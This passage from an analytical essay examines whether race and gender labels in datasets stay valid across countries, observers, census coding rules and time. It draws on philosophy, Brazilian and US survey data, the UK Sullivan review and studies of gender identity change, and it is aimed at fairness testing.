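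On Tuvel's account, a society can reasonably refuse to recognize even a sincere claim to an identity unless the person can come to know what it is like to live and be treated as a member of the group. This rules out people who identify as wolves. She borrows the emphasis on treatment from Sally Haslanger, who defines a racial group by the privileged or subordinate position that others give to people whose bodies they read as signs of a certain ancestry. In Tuvel's most persuasive example, which involves no transition, a Black American couple adopt a dark-skinned baby from India. The boy grows up in a Black family and a Black church, calls himself Black and meets the same discrimination as his siblings, but an ancestry rule still puts him in a different race.

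Cressida Heyes, another philosopher, had already argued that shared beliefs limit which changes are possible, and that Americans believe race comes partly from ancestors while sex belongs to the body. Tuvel replies that, by the same reasoning, a transgender person in a less tolerant society should have given up on transitioning. That is a good reply about what a society should allow, but it doesn't show that Dolezal became Black under the rules Americans used in 2015. Tuvel herself writes that changing race is possible in theory, but that in practice it depends on a society's willingness to adjust its rules.

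Her best-known critics also argue about what the rules for classification should be. Dembroff and Payton (2020), in *Why We Shouldn't Compare Transracial to Transgender Identity*, hold that racial inequality accumulates across generations, and that a society that wants to repair it has to know who inherited it. They cite research that links Black American women's higher rates of pregnancy complications to the lasting effects of racism on earlier generations. They conclude that a race label should track that inheritance. They argue that gender inequality mostly doesn't accumulate this way, because most households include more than one gender. They also value respect for a person's own identity, but in the one case they discuss, identification as Black in the United States, they think the harm to reparations outweighs it.

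A critic on the blog Why Evolution Is True, in *A new comparison of transgender and transracial identities* (2021), replied that parents also pass on the attitudes that keep women unequal, and that it makes little difference whether a family passes on inequality or the attitudes behind it. Black immigrants pose a harder problem for tying race to inherited inequality. In *Why the Transgender–Transracial Analogy Holds Up*, James Dyer (2026) imagines a Black person who moves to the United States from a country with far less racial inequality, where her family has lived for generations. If she counts as Black in the United States, the label doesn't track inherited American inequality, and if she doesn't, it is unclear what race she is. The example shows that one label can't be both a person's ordinary race and a record of who is owed reparations. A reparations scheme would still need some record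 of descent.

Dyer asks whether the objections in other replies would also exclude transgender people. Kris Sealey argues that a person isn't Black without a past in which others treated her as Black. A parallel rule for gender would exclude women who transitioned as adults, and Sealey doesn't say how many years of such treatment would be enough. She also makes acceptance depend on a kind of collective co-signing, which Tuvel (2018), in *Racial Transitions and Controversial Positions*, considers a dangerous condition for anyone's identity. Botts objects that White people can opt into Blackness and opt out when it becomes a disadvantage, but sceptics make a similar complaint about male privilege and transgender women.

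Dyer allows that Americans may more readily take a White person for Black than take someone raised as a boy for a woman. His conclusion is conditional, so a reader can agree with it and either accept both racial and gender transition or reject both. It therefore can't establish that anyone's race has changed.

### One man in two countries

Daniel, an invented man, grew up in New Orleans. One of his grandparents was Black and the other three were White. He has light brown skin and calls himself Black, and everyone who knows him at home agrees. At 35 he moves to São Paulo, where, suppose, his neighbours and colleagues all class him as White. (How often Brazilians would really do so is a matter for surveys.)

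| What decides race | Label in New Orleans | Label in São Paulo |
|---|---|---|
| Ancestry, by the American rule | Black | Black, and his neighbours are mistaken |
| Local practice (Root) | Black | White |
| Self-identification together with social treatment (Tuvel) | Black | Unclear: he identifies as Black and people treat him as White |
| Inherited American inequality (Dembroff and Payton) | Black | Black for American purposes, with no answer for Brazilian ones |

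The ancestry row depends on which rule is used. Someone who applied the Brazilian neighbours' rule everywhere would conclude that Daniel was also White in New Orleans and that his American friends were wrong. His four grandparents are consistent with both that conclusion and his friends' view. Counting grandparents doesn't settle his race, because somebody first had to class one of them as Black.

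On Root's account both labels are correct, and Daniel changed race when he moved to São Paulo. Moving back would make him Black again. This is less strange than it sounds, because other facts also depend on local rules. A 19-year-old, for example, is old enough to buy beer in London but underage in Chicago. However, being underage in Chicago has no lasting effect on someone who flies to London. Daniel's schooling, savings and health still reflect 35 years as a Black American when he arrives in São Paulo, and his local label does not show this.

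Tuvel's account doesn't give a clear answer, because her two conditions conflict. She would probably let Daniel go on calling himself Black, since he already knows what it is like to live as a Black man. If he came to think of himself as White after some years in Brazil, both conditions would support that identity.

### One lasting label, one per place, or one the person controls

Suppose Daniel's employer has offices in both cities and keeps a single personnel file. If ancestry decides race, the file needs one race label for him, and the employer would only need to ask again to correct a mistake, such as one caused by a grandparent Daniel didn't know about. It would be safer to store each person's ancestry and work out the label from it, because if the rule changed, as it did in 1989, the employer could recalculate the labels instead of asking everyone again. But many people can't supply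 their ancestry. Dyer points out that the US census asks people about their origins but has no comprehensive way to check the answers.

If local practice determines a person's race, the dataset needs a separate label for each place, recorded with the place and date. Daniel's old label is still correct for New Orleans, but the São Paulo office has to collect its own. If someone doesn't move, their label stays correct until the people around them start classifying race differently. On Root's view, people who tick different boxes on different forms haven't changed race.

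If self-identification determines a person's race, only Daniel can change his label, and he can do so at any time. A manager who changed it based on his photograph would be wrong by definition. This view goes further than Tuvel's, which also gives weight to how other people treat the person and so calls for a second column recording how others see him.

In *Changing Identities* (Blog of the APA, 2021), Tuvel also allows for classification by ancestry, since "different classifications matter for different purposes." A study of Tay-Sachs disease, which is inherited, can include only people born to Ashkenazi Jewish families, even though converts are Jews too. A reparations scheme can be based on documented descent from enslaved African Americans, while a policy against present discrimination can be based on whom people now treat as Black. Dyer suggests recording ancestral race and social race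 separately, as some forms do with natal sex and gender identity.

With separate columns, the employer could use Daniel's record in two tests. It should count him as White when testing whether recruiters in São Paulo favour applicants they see as White, and as Black when testing whether the company's starting salaries carry over pay gaps from earlier American jobs.

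## Does a race label hold across countries, observers and category lists?

In a Brazilian survey, people report their race and interviewers rate their skin colour. The results suggest that Brazilians would be more likely to class Daniel, the invented man from New Orleans, as "Brown" than as White, and that his label would depend on the year and the part of the country. American forms don't have a "Brown" group. Within one country, a race label also depends on who is looking at the face and how officials code the answers. In 2020, a change in American census coding moved millions of people into a different group.

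### Brazil: the same skin colour, a different answer

*The changing relationship between racial identity and skin color in Brazil* (Freeman, Telles and Goldberg, 2024) uses six rounds of a national opinion survey in which 8,804 people described themselves as White, Brown (*pardo*, roughly "mixed") or Black. Interviewers separately rated each person's skin on an 11-point scale, which the researchers grouped into light (1 to 3), medium (4 to 6) and dark (7 to 11). Interviewers spoke to new people in each round, so the survey shows how the country changed, not how any one person did.

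The share who called themselves Black rose from 10.6 percent in 2010 to 20.5 percent in 2023. Darker skin can't explain the rise, because the interviewers' average rating moved slightly towards lighter skin, from 4.41 to 4.12. Instead, people with a given skin colour became more likely to call themselves Black. The table shows the model's estimates for 2010 and 2023.

| Skin, as the interviewer rated it | Answers White | Answers Brown | Answers Black |
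|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 77% → 59% | 22% → 38% | rare in every round |
| Medium | 23% → under 7% | most people in every round | 8% → 31% |
| Dark | rare in every round | 42% → 25% | 56% → 74% |

The top row is less reliable than the other two. Interviewers rated 43 percent of people as light in 2023, up from 36 percent in 2010, so the later "light" group probably includes people whom an earlier interviewer would have called medium. When Freeman and colleagues held the mix of skin colours constant, the share of light-skinned people answering Brown rose only from 30 to 35 percent. This adjustment barely changed the estimates for medium and dark skin.

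Brazil introduced racial quotas during these years. A few public universities began using them in 2003, and Congress extended them to all federal universities in 2012 and to new civil service jobs in 2014. The quotas give people a reason to identify as non-White, and the laws set up commissions to check whether a candidate's appearance matches the claim. If quotas were the main cause, the change should be largest among educated people, who are most likely to apply for those places. Freeman and colleagues found only small differences by education, most of which could not be distinguished from chance. They also point to a growing Black consciousness movement as a possible cause, but their survey can't measure it directly.

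When people change how they report their race, old labels become outdated, whatever the reason. Suppose a Brazilian company recorded applicants' self-reported race in 2010 and used those labels to audit a hiring tool in 2023. Many of the applicants recorded as Brown would by then have answered Black, although they had never left the country and their skin colour was the same.

If Daniel had grown up Brazilian and an interviewer had rated his skin medium in 2023, the estimated chance that he would call himself White is less than 7 percent. If the interviewer had rated it light, the chance would be 59 percent. These estimates are based on how people classify themselves, and his neighbours might see him differently, so they only suggest how local practice would classify him.

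His city matters too. Among people in the same colour band and of similar age, education and wealth, the model's estimated odds of answering Brown instead of White were about nine times as high in Brazil's Northeast as in its South. Interviewers in the two regions may use the colour scale differently, which could account for some of that. But the difference is large for a single country, and it makes Root's question about how big a "place" is a practical one, because a label collected in Salvador may not hold in Porto Alegre.

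### Germany: no official race label to carry over

An American race label has no counterpart in German official statistics. Germany omits race because of the Nazis' use of racial records, and France, Spain, Belgium, Denmark and Italy also exclude ethnic categories from their statistics, according to *Racial re-inscriptions?* (Kim, 2025). Britain is the main European exception.

German researchers have long used "migration background" instead, which depends on whether a person or their parents were born abroad. It leaves out Black Germans who were born in Germany to German-born parents, and it includes White immigrants from Western Europe or North America who may never experience racism. *The dilemma of using racial and ethnic categories in biomedical research* (Kidane Gebremeskel, Meeks and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar Dutch label that once divided people into "Western" and "non-Western"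 backgrounds. It counted White Afrikaners from South Africa as non-Western and people of Japanese or Indonesian background as Western. The Dutch have since dropped that division.

A person's birthplace never changes, so a tester who reuses old data that includes it does not need to ask again. But birthplace does not measure race, and it becomes less useful with each generation born in the country.

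Since 2020, when Germans were debating racism after far-right attacks in Halle and Hanau, survey researchers have tried two replacements. One asks people whether others usually take them for foreign or non-White. The other asks people to identify themselves, mostly by choosing from a fixed list. Supporters argue that the state ignores people and problems it has no figures for.

Kim accepts that the numbers are useful but worries that a list of tick boxes leads people to think of identity as a fixed trait, even though it shifts with the situation. A statistical model then treats the trait as the cause of a person's low income, when the cause is how other people treated them. Kim draws on the theorist Boger, who argued that a movement can achieve at most two of three aims at once: making minorities seem normal, empowering them as a group, and dissolving the category that defines them.

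Kim's argument is theoretical, with no data showing that surveys harden anyone's identity. Brazil is some evidence against the simplest form of the worry. Its government counts people by race and ties university places to their answers, yet Brazilians have become more willing to change those answers. However, Brazil fits Kim's broader claim that official categories help produce the identities they record.

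An employer testing a hiring tool in Germany would therefore have to collect new labels, even if it already had labels from its American office. If it is worried that recruiters favour applicants they see as German, the question about how others see the person is probably the closest match. The answer is self-reported, but it measures perceived race.

### Why two observers label one face differently

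An annotator labeling a photograph compares the face with the racial types she learned in her own country, then picks a label from a list someone else wrote. Annotators in São Paulo and Chicago learned different types, even if they use the same list. The Brazilian is used to a large group between Black and White. If the list has no such group, she has to decide for herself whether a face she thinks of as *pardo* goes under Black, White or Hispanic.

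Observers disagree even when they share a country and its categories. *The Gendered Impacts of Perceived Skin Tone* (2026), a study of African American siblings between 1870 and 1940, cites Hill's finding that, among American interviewers in the early 1990s, White interviewers rated Black respondents' skin as darker than Black interviewers did, and Black interviewers rated White respondents' skin as lighter than White interviewers did. In the Brazilian survey, the odds of answering Black rather than White were about 17 percent lower for people whose interviewer had medium skin than for those whose interviewer had light skin, after allowing for the colour rating. Either the interviewers used the scale differently, or respondents adjusted their answer to the person asking.

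Observers also respond to signs of status, as the dispute over Saperstein and Penner's interviewers showed. The sibling study reduces this problem by using a classification from childhood, before the person had a job or income, though the rest of the family could still have influenced the observer.

*One Label, One Billion Faces* (Khan and Fu, 2021) tested whether racial categories with nearly the same names meant the same thing in several computer vision face datasets. Khan and Fu trained a separate image classifier on each dataset and compared how the classifiers labeled the same photographs. They found that each dataset had largely its own racial system, and that some categories were much less consistent than others. The labels also seemed to follow stereotypes, since members of an ethnic group who didn't look typical of it tended to fall outside the category. Some of the disagreement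 comes from classifier errors on unfamiliar pictures, so this method can't show that the human annotators disagreed as often.

Agreement on race labels is very high in some recent datasets. In *SynPAIN* (2025), a collection of artificial faces showing pain or no pain, two annotators matched the intended race 93 and 90.5 percent of the time. Their kappa, a score where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement, was 0.92. But an AI system generated these faces to represent named groups, so they are likely to look typical of those groups, while many real applicants don't.

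*Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* built its race labels from about seven million images whose captions contained words such as the names of countries. Three AI models labelled each person, and the researchers kept an image only if all three chose the race that the caption suggested. They acknowledge that this finds people with visual features commonly associated with a race. The labels agree because the rule drops everyone about whom the models disagree, which would include many multiracial people. The dataset is therefore a poor guide to how an algorithm treats the people left out.

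Another way to make annotators agree is to teach them the same examples of each race. *DebiasPI* (2025), a method for reducing bias in AI image generators, gave its annotators a codebook with nine races based on American government definitions, each illustrated by one male and one female public figure. The examples were meant to reduce confusion, since people are generally worse at telling apart faces of other races. They probably did, but annotators in Nairobi or Seoul who followed the same codebook would still be using American categories. High agreement shows that the annotators applied one scheme consistently, but it is little evidence that people where the system is used would apply the same scheme.

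### Skin-tone scales

A researcher can avoid racial categories by recording skin tone. The Monk Skin Tone scale, now common in image research, has ten reference colours from very light to very dark, and the annotator picks the closest. Skin tone is a better label than race for testing whether a camera or face detector works worse on dark skin, and the ten colours are the same in every country.

Annotators still find skin tone hard to judge. In *Skin Tone in the Wild* (2026), one expert labelled 3,564 people, and two more annotators checked 1,000 of them. All three followed a ten-page protocol that told them to ignore race and lighting. Their exact agreement was 38.8 percent. This measure counts a one-step difference as a disagreement, so the figure is lower than it would be on a coarser scale. Grouping the tones helps. DebiasPI used three bands: 1 to 3, 4 to 6 and 7 to 10. But someone on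 the border between tones 3 and 4 can still end up in either band.

In *Demographic Variability in Face Image Quality Measures* (2025), researchers used a program to fill in missing race, gender and age labels, but they labelled the skin tone of 902 people by hand because they knew of no reliable automatic method.

Skin-tone ratings can also drift. Interviewers in the Brazilian survey rated 13.8 percent of people as dark in 2010, 20.3 percent in 2012 and 15.0 percent in 2014. Brazilians' skin can't have changed that much in four years, but the samples and interviewers differed. A tester comparing 2010 with 2012 would have seen an apparent change in the population that was mostly due to the measurement.

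Most importantly, tone can't replace race in a test for racial discrimination. In 2023, Brazilians with medium skin were spread over all three races. Many groups that face discrimination differ little in tone from groups that don't. A Lebanese American and an Irish American may match the same colour on the scale, and a recruiter who never sees a photograph can still reject the Lebanese applicant because of her name. Anti-discrimination laws and their reporting forms also use race, so a selection rate for tones 7 to 10 would not satisfy New York's hiring rule. Tone is useful alongside race in a dataset of faces, but has little use in a dataset of résumés.

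### When a new coding rule looks like a population change

The United States has revised its federal list of race and ethnicity categories several times, and some revisions changed who decides a person's category as well as which categories exist. The 1977 standard had four races, treated Hispanic origin separately, and put a person of mixed background in the category that best matched "recognition in his community" (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The 1997 standard emphasized self-identification. A personnel file from 1990 may therefore record under "race" how others saw a mixed employee, while one from 2005 records under the same heading how she saw herself.

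Small changes in a question's wording can change how many people are recorded in a group. In 1970 the US Hispanic question offered "Central or South American" as an answer, and many people from the central and southern United States probably ticked it. In Mexico's 2010 census, a small change to the ethnicity question more than doubled the recorded Indigenous population. *The "Rise" of Multiracials?* (Ventura and Flores, 2025) mentions both cases.

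The US census recorded 9 million people with two or more races in 2010 and 33.8 million in 2020, an increase of 276 percent. Their share of the population rose from 2.9 to 10.2 percent. Some commentators took this to mean that Americans were abandoning the "one-drop" rule, which classed anyone with a Black ancestor as Black.

Ventura and Flores trace most of the increase to how the Census Bureau coded written answers. In both 2010 and 2020, the race question had a "Some Other Race" box with a write-in line. If someone ticked Korean and wrote "Costa Rican" on that line, coders in 2010 ignored "Costa Rican" and recorded the person as Asian. In 2020 they accepted it as a race and recorded the same answers as Asian and Some Other Race, which made the person multiracial.

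The effect was large among Hispanic people, who often write their family's country on that line. In the American Community Survey, the share of Hispanic people with exactly two races, one of them Some Other Race, rose from 2.3 percent in 2010 to 36 percent in 2020. The share rose by a similar amount in every generation, including people born in the 1940s, so most of the increase presumably did not come from people changing how they saw their own race.

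Ventura and Flores tested their explanation in two ways. First, they recoded the 2020 and 2021 answers to approximate the 2010 rules, using people's reported ancestry. In the raw data, a Hispanic person's odds of counting as multiracial were 15.7 times as high in 2021 as in 2010, after adjusting for age, income, region and several other factors. After the recoding, they were 0.8 times as high. Second, they checked the Current Population Survey, another large government survey, which had kept its race question and barely changed its processing. The odds in that survey stayed the same.

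They estimate that the coding change doubled the multiracial share of the whole population. If so, the 10.2 percent share recorded in 2020 would have been about 5.1 percent under the old rules, a rise of 2.2 percentage points since 2010. The coding change would then account for the other 5.1 points, or about 70 percent of the growth. This is only approximate, because the doubling comes from the yearly survey and the 10.2 percent from the census.

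Some of the growth is real, since younger generations are more multiracial than older ones under either set of rules, as expected after decades of rising intermarriage. The Current Population Survey is an imperfect check because its form gives people less room to write in an origin, but a sudden cultural change should still have shown up there, and it didn't. *Fight over race questions intensifies ahead of 2030 Census deadline* (Contreras, 2026) reports that the Census Bureau attributes a substantial share of the increase to better question design, coding and processing.

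Linked records support the same conclusion. When Anders and colleagues matched people's 2020 survey answers to their 2010 census answers, the number of Hispanic multiracial people in the sample had grown fortyfold, and about 80 percent of them had been recorded as Hispanic and White in 2010. Comparing the two files would have shown a huge amount of response change, but most of it would have come from how the answers were coded.

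The coding of Middle Eastern and North African people changed in a similar way. Before 2020, the bureau coded a written answer such as "Lebanese" or "Egyptian" as White. In the 2020 survey data, these answers could be coded as a separate group, even though the form had no box for it. Anders and colleagues found that 89 percent of the people who moved into the new group had been in the White group in 2010. An analyst who didn't know about the coding change would see large numbers of people leaving the White group.

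The size of this group also depends on who counts as a member. *How Many People in the U.S. Are Middle Eastern or North African?* (Meguerditchian, 2026) gives 3.1 million people for 2024 using reported ancestry alone, and 5.2 million when it also uses birthplace, language, family relationships and race.

Processing can also unintentionally change who is counted in a category. In the 2020 survey, the bureau counted as Hispanic at least 416,000 Brazilians who had described themselves that way. Its rules normally exclude Brazilians from that category, so Ventura and Flores had to remove them before comparing the years.

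### The 2024 federal standard and where it stands

The 2024 revision of the federal standard responds to these problems by merging the two questions and adding a Middle Eastern or North African category. "Hispanic or Latino" is now one option alongside the races, and OMB (2024) encourages people to select all options that apply. That should shrink the Some Other Race group, which agencies could do little with. Critics worry that a single question blurs the difference between race and ethnicity and may hide Black Latinos, who could report both on the old form without ticking two boxes in one list. This worry is reasonable, and its seriousness depends on how many Black Latinos tick both.

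The 2024 standard formally remains in force, but agencies are following it unevenly. When OMB (2025) first postponed the deadlines, it stated that the 2024 provisions continued in effect. Some agencies have already changed their surveys, according to Michigan Public's *Trump officials propose sweeping changes to the census* (2026). The Census Bureau had planned to use the new question in the 2027 American Community Survey, but in May 2026 it announced that it would keep the 1997 standard, as Talking Points Memo's *Census Bureau Quietly Scraps Plan for Improved Data Collection* (2026) reported. A trial run for the next census, which ended in August, used the 2020 questions.

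In September the Census Bureau (2026) went much further, proposing a rule to restrict demographic questions on the census and arguing that the count should be "colorblind". The 2030 census would then not ask about race or ethnicity, for the first time since 1790. Federal race statistics would continue, because the bureau could use government records and keep asking about race in its yearly survey. But Contreras notes that the bureau has not explained how it would produce detailed counts without people's own answers.

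Hands Off Our Census (2026), a campaign against the proposal, counted 149,928 public comments submitted before the November 2 deadline. An outside analysis of the first 52,424 published comments found that 86 percent opposed the proposal, though people who choose to comment are not a random sample. Six former census directors also commented, according to The Census Project's *Mayors, Businesses, Bishops, and Six Former Census Directors* (2026). The bureau must send Congress the topics for the 2030 census by April 1, 2027.

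An employer choosing a category list in December 2026 therefore can't simply copy the census. The 2024 list is the official standard, the largest federal survey will use the 1997 list for at least another year, and either could change again. The proposal would also affect inferred labels, because the method that estimates race from surnames and addresses needs census tables of race by surname and neighbourhood. If the 2030 census has no race question, its users will have to rely on increasingly outdated 2020 tables or on counts that the government built from other records.

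### Converting an old list to a new one

An analyst whose race labels use an old category list can estimate how many people would choose each category on a new list without asking everybody again. This requires a sample of people who have answered using both lists. The analyst finds what share of each old group in the sample chose each new category, then splits the full old group in those proportions.

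For example, an employer might have race labels for 1,000 staff, simplified here to three values: White, Black, and two or more races. It wants totals for a list that adds Middle Eastern or North African. The shares in this example are invented.

| Old label | Staff | White | Black | Middle Eastern or North African | Two or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 800 | 94% = 752 | 0 | 4% = 32 | 2% = 16 |
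| Black | 100 | 0 | 95% = 95 | 1% = 1 | 4% = 4 |
| Two or more | 100 | 15% = 15 | 10% = 10 | 5% = 5 | 70% = 70 |
| **New total** | **1,000** | **767** | **105** | **38** | **90** |

Each new total is the sum of its column. The total for new group *j* is the sum of *N*(*i*) × *s*(*i*, *j*) over all old groups *i*, where *N*(*i*) is the number of people in old group *i* and *s*(*i*, *j*) is the share of them who choose *j*.

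The shares have to come from people like the employer's staff. Shares from Michigan, which has a large Arab American population, would overstate the number of Arab American staff in most other states. Asking both questions on the same day also helps. If months pass between them, several percent of people will change their answer anyway, and the analyst will mistake those changes for an effect of the new list.

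The estimate is imprecise when groups are small. If the sample contains 400 people with the old label White and 16 of them choose the new category, the share is 4 percent, with a margin of error of about 2 percentage points. The employer's estimate of 32 people could then range from about 17 to 47.

Splitting the White group requires the share of its members who belong in the new Middle Eastern category. The finding that 89 percent of the new Middle Eastern group had been White is the reverse share, so it can't be used for this. In the employer's table, 32 of the 38 people in the new category (84 percent) had been White, but only 4 percent of the White staff belong in it. An analyst who confused the two shares would move 84 percent of the White staff instead of 4 percent.

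Even if the shares are exactly right, the method gives only totals, not labels for individuals. The employer knows that about 32 of its 800 White staff would choose the new category, but not which ones. If it gives everyone the most likely new label, all 800 stay White and the new group loses most of its members. If it picks 32 of them at random, each pick has a 4 percent chance of being right, so on average only one or two will belong in the new group.

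This can hide a real gap in a fairness test. Suppose the company promotes 10 percent of the 32 and 20 percent of its other White-labelled staff, which comes to 19.6 percent of all 800. If the employer picks 32 people at random to stand in for the real 32, both they and the remaining staff will have a promotion rate of 19.6 percent on average, so the expected gap is zero when the real one is 10 points. Counting each of the 800 as 94 percent White and 4 percent Middle Eastern doesn't help, because everyone then contributes to the two rates in the same proportion. The employer could make better guesses from surnames or birthplaces, but those inferred labels would have errors of their own.

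Converting from a detailed list to a simpler one is easier if the employer kept the original answers. Someone who ticks both White and Middle Eastern on the new form belongs under White on the old list and under "two or more" on the new one. An employer that stored both ticks can work out either label, but one that stored only "two or more" can't tell this person from a colleague who ticked White and Black.

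Health researchers who need one race label per person often use race bridging. Kidane Gebremeskel and colleagues explain that a model learns from earlier surveys in which multiracial people also had to name one main race, then assigns one race to each multiracial person in the new data. They object that the results carry over whatever pressures shaped those forced choices, and make the population look simpler than it is. In 2000, for civil rights purposes, OMB told agencies to use a blunter rule and count anyone who reported White and one minority race under the minority race. The two methods can give the same person different labels, and in a small county the choice of method can noticeably change the recorded number of American Indian or Asian residents.

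## How often does gender change?

Most people give the same gender every time a survey asks them. In an American panel that ran from 2014 to 2022, about 1% of adults and almost 10% of teenagers changed the gender identity they reported. A column headed "gender" may instead record the sex on a birth certificate, which almost never changes, or a stranger's impression of a photograph, which can change with the person's hairstyle.

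### Sex at birth, gender identity and perceived gender

Sex at birth is the category, nearly always male or female, that a doctor or midwife records for a newborn, usually after looking at its genitals. Gender identity is a person's own sense of being a man, a woman or something else. Perceived gender is the gender an observer thinks someone is. Researchers call people *cisgender* if their identity matches their sex at birth and *transgender* if it doesn't. *Nonbinary* people identify as neither a man nor a woman, or as a mixture of both.

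Maria, an invented British employee, has a 1985 birth certificate that lists her as male. She ticked "man" when she joined her company in 2015, and she has lived as a woman since 2019.

| What the column holds | Maria in 2015 | Maria in 2026 | What can change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex at birth | Male | Male | Almost nothing, apart from the correction of a mistake |
| Certificated sex | Male | Female, if she has a certificate | A Gender Recognition Certificate, which changes a person's legal sex in the UK |
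| Gender identity | Man | Woman | Her sense of her gender, the answers on the form, or how safe she feels giving a true one |
| Perceived gender | Man | Woman, to most people who meet her | Her appearance, voice or name, and who is looking |

If Maria already thought of herself as a woman in 2015, her answer changed but her identity did not. Surveys record answers, so every rate of change below combines people whose identity changed with people who only changed their answer.

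### Which one should a dataset hold?

This question has become a political dispute in Britain, where in February 2024 the government commissioned Alice Sullivan, a professor at University College London, to review official data. *Review of data, statistics and research on sex and gender* (Sullivan, 2025) recommends that public bodies collect sex by default and define it as sex at birth. One of her reasons, which bears directly on old labels, is that sex at birth is "constant across time and across jurisdictions", whereas legal sex differs between countries and may change with the law.

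She also shows that a column's heading is now a poor guide to what the survey asked. Her team classified the questions in more than 500 surveys held by a British data archive. In the 1970s, 59 out of 60 asked about sex and called it sex. From 2020 onwards, only 12 out of 70 did. Another 11 asked about sex but called it gender, 29 asked about identity and called it gender, and 18 called it gender identity. An analyst who merges a "gender" column from 1995 with one from 2021 is probably merging sex with identity.

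Sullivan wants to keep collecting identity, but with a separate question about whether someone is transgender, because a single list such as "male, female, nonbinary, other" collects sex from most people and identity from the rest.

In a February 2026 critique, discussed in the University of Glasgow's *UK research and trans inclusion threatened by Sullivan Review recommendations* (2026), Jay Todd and Felicity Callard of the university argue that making people state their birth sex overrides their autonomy, and that a list with two options leaves some people born with variations in sex characteristics without an accurate answer. They also object to the Sullivan Review's support for recording sex by observation, which they think could miscategorise transgender and cisgender people alike. Sullivan does require such records to be marked as observed, but an observer sees a person's appearance,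 not their birth certificate, so a "sex" column filled in this way holds perceived gender.

Sullivan's argument from constancy is correct but incomplete for a fairness dataset, because the right label depends on what is being tested. A test for bias among recruiters should count Maria as a woman because recruiters see her as one, but a hospital deciding whom to invite for screening may well need her sex at birth. Transgender people are a small share of most workforces, so either label gives nearly the same gap between men and women.

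Testing whether a tool treats transgender women worse requires two columns of data. These could come from either Sullivan's pair of questions or the "two-step" method, which asks for sex assigned at birth and then for current gender. *Demographic Differences in Responses to a Two-Step Gender Identity Measure* (Pao, Julian and colleagues, 2025) describes the two-step method as one of the most commonly recommended. Supporters of the two approaches disagree about wording, since Sullivan rejects the phrase "assigned at birth", and about whether people may decline to answer. Sullivan would let people skip the sex question for some purposes, but possibly not in medical or safeguarding records.

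In April 2025 the UK Supreme Court ruled that "sex" in the Equality Act, the main British anti-discrimination law, means sex at birth (House of Commons Library, *Supreme Court judgment on the meaning of "sex" in the Equality Act*). In October 2026 government statisticians published a standard for asking about sex that covers both sex at birth and certificated sex, according to the Government Statistical Service's workplan (2024). They are still working on a standard for gender identity.

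The ruling has already changed how one widely used group gap is measured. Since May 2026, government guidance has told employers to base their gender pay gap reports on biological sex. *Gender pay gap reporting* (Meyer and Larter, 2026) calls this a marked change. A company that counted Maria as a woman now has to count her as a man, although nothing about her has changed.

### Rates in adults and teenagers

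The research organisation NORC repeatedly surveys AmeriSpeak, a panel of Americans recruited from randomly drawn home addresses. NORC's *Should you be re-asking sexual orientation and gender identity in your surveys?* compared the answers that panel members gave between 2014 and 2022. It found that 1.2 percent of adults and 9.6 percent of teenagers reported a different gender identity at some point. The answers came from both panel updates and surveys on particular topics, so the time between them probably varied from person to person, and the totals can't be converted into a yearly rate. A separate national study, cited in *Trajectories of Gender Identity and Depressive Symptoms in Youths* (Real, Lobato and Russell, 2024), found a change in gender identity among about 1 percent of Americans over four years, more often in younger generations.

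These are the best figures for adults in general, because random recruitment gives almost everyone a chance of being in the sample. They still include people whose answers changed because they clicked the wrong box, answered by phone one year and online the next, or got a new list of options.

The Canadian COMPASS study shows how much those other causes can matter. It emails a yearly health survey to all students at participating secondary schools, except those whose parents withdraw them. In 2020–2021 the survey included the question "Are you female or male?" A year later, two questions replaced it, one about sex assigned at birth and one about gender. In *Redefining the gender identity spectrum in longitudinal studies*, Varatharajan, Amores and colleagues (2025) matched 11,618 students across the two years and found that 639 (5.5 percent) gave a gender answer that didn't correspond to their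 earlier one. Their published counts are detailed enough to sort the 639 by what happened.

| First year to second year | Students |
|---|---|
| Declined to answer in one year but not in the other | 230 |
| "Female" or "male", then nonbinary or "I describe my gender differently" | 205 |
| "I describe my gender differently", then nonbinary | 74 |
| "Female", then boy, or "male", then girl | 67 |
| "I describe my gender differently", then girl or boy | 63 |

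The 230 students who declined to answer once gave no sign that their identity had changed. The 74 in the third row may have changed their answer only because "nonbinary" was not an option in the first year. Without these two rows, 335 students remain, or 2.9 percent, and some of them may not have changed either. For example, a transgender boy could reasonably have answered "female" when the question seemed to be about sex and "boy" when it was plainly about gender.

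The figure may also be too low because of how the researchers matched students' surveys. COMPASS had always used the sex question as part of the code that links a student's surveys. The researchers built a new code without it but kept only students whom both codes linked. This dropped 189 others, some of whom may have failed the old match because their answer had changed.

### The Trans Youth Project

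The longest of these studies to follow children began in 2013 at the University of Washington. deMayo, Gallagher and colleagues (2025), in *Stability and Change in Gender Identity and Sexual Orientation*, report on 912 young people who were 8 years old on average at their first visit and 14 at their latest. They belong to three groups:

- 317 transgender children who, with their parents' support, had changed their name, clothes and pronouns by the age of 12. The researchers found them through support groups, camps, conferences and word of mouth.
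- 218 of their brothers and sisters, all cisgender at the start.
- 377 unrelated cisgender children, matched to the transgender children by age and gender. Most came from a list of families near Seattle who had volunteered for university research.

More than 80 percent of the young people kept the same gender throughout. The transgender children were no more likely to change than their siblings or the comparison group. In all three groups, most changes were to a nonbinary identity, and fewer were away from one. Of those who began as cisgender, 11.9 percent had a different gender identity at their latest report.

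Wang describes gender as changing unpredictably, and these results mostly agree with her about individuals. The researchers found no age at which change was especially likely, and unusually masculine or feminine behaviour in childhood did not consistently predict it. In the NORC figures, though, teenagers changed their answer eight times as often as adults, so age can help predict how often a group's answers will change.

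Some of the apparent change comes from how gender is measured. At 1,423 visits, a young person answered at least two gender questions clearly enough to classify. At 167 of those visits, about 12 percent, the answers fell into different categories. Two researchers reviewed these cases and settled on one label for each. Many of the conflicts were probably fine distinctions, such as "boy" on one question and "nonbinary boy" on another, which the main analysis treats as the same. A dataset that stored every distinction would show more change than one that stored three categories.

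The 11.9 percent is not a national rate. In a 2023 government survey, 5.5 percent of American high school students said they were transgender or unsure whether they were, which is about half as high, although the questions differ. Families knew before joining that the project was about transgender children, which probably discouraged some from taking part. Among the families of the comparison children, 63 percent called themselves liberal and 3 percent conservative, and half had a household income above about $150,000. Children in such families may be freer than most to try out a different identity, or at least to tell a researcher about it.

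### Why the rates differ so much

Real and colleagues found a change in gender among 18.3 percent of 366 young people over about two years. Community leaders recruited them in two American cities from agencies and college groups for LGBT youth, and the analysis included only people who took part at least three times. Another study, which Varatharajan and colleagues cite, followed 183 transgender or gender-diverse teenagers and found a change in 28.9 percent within 18 months.

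| Who took part | Time between answers | Gave a different gender |
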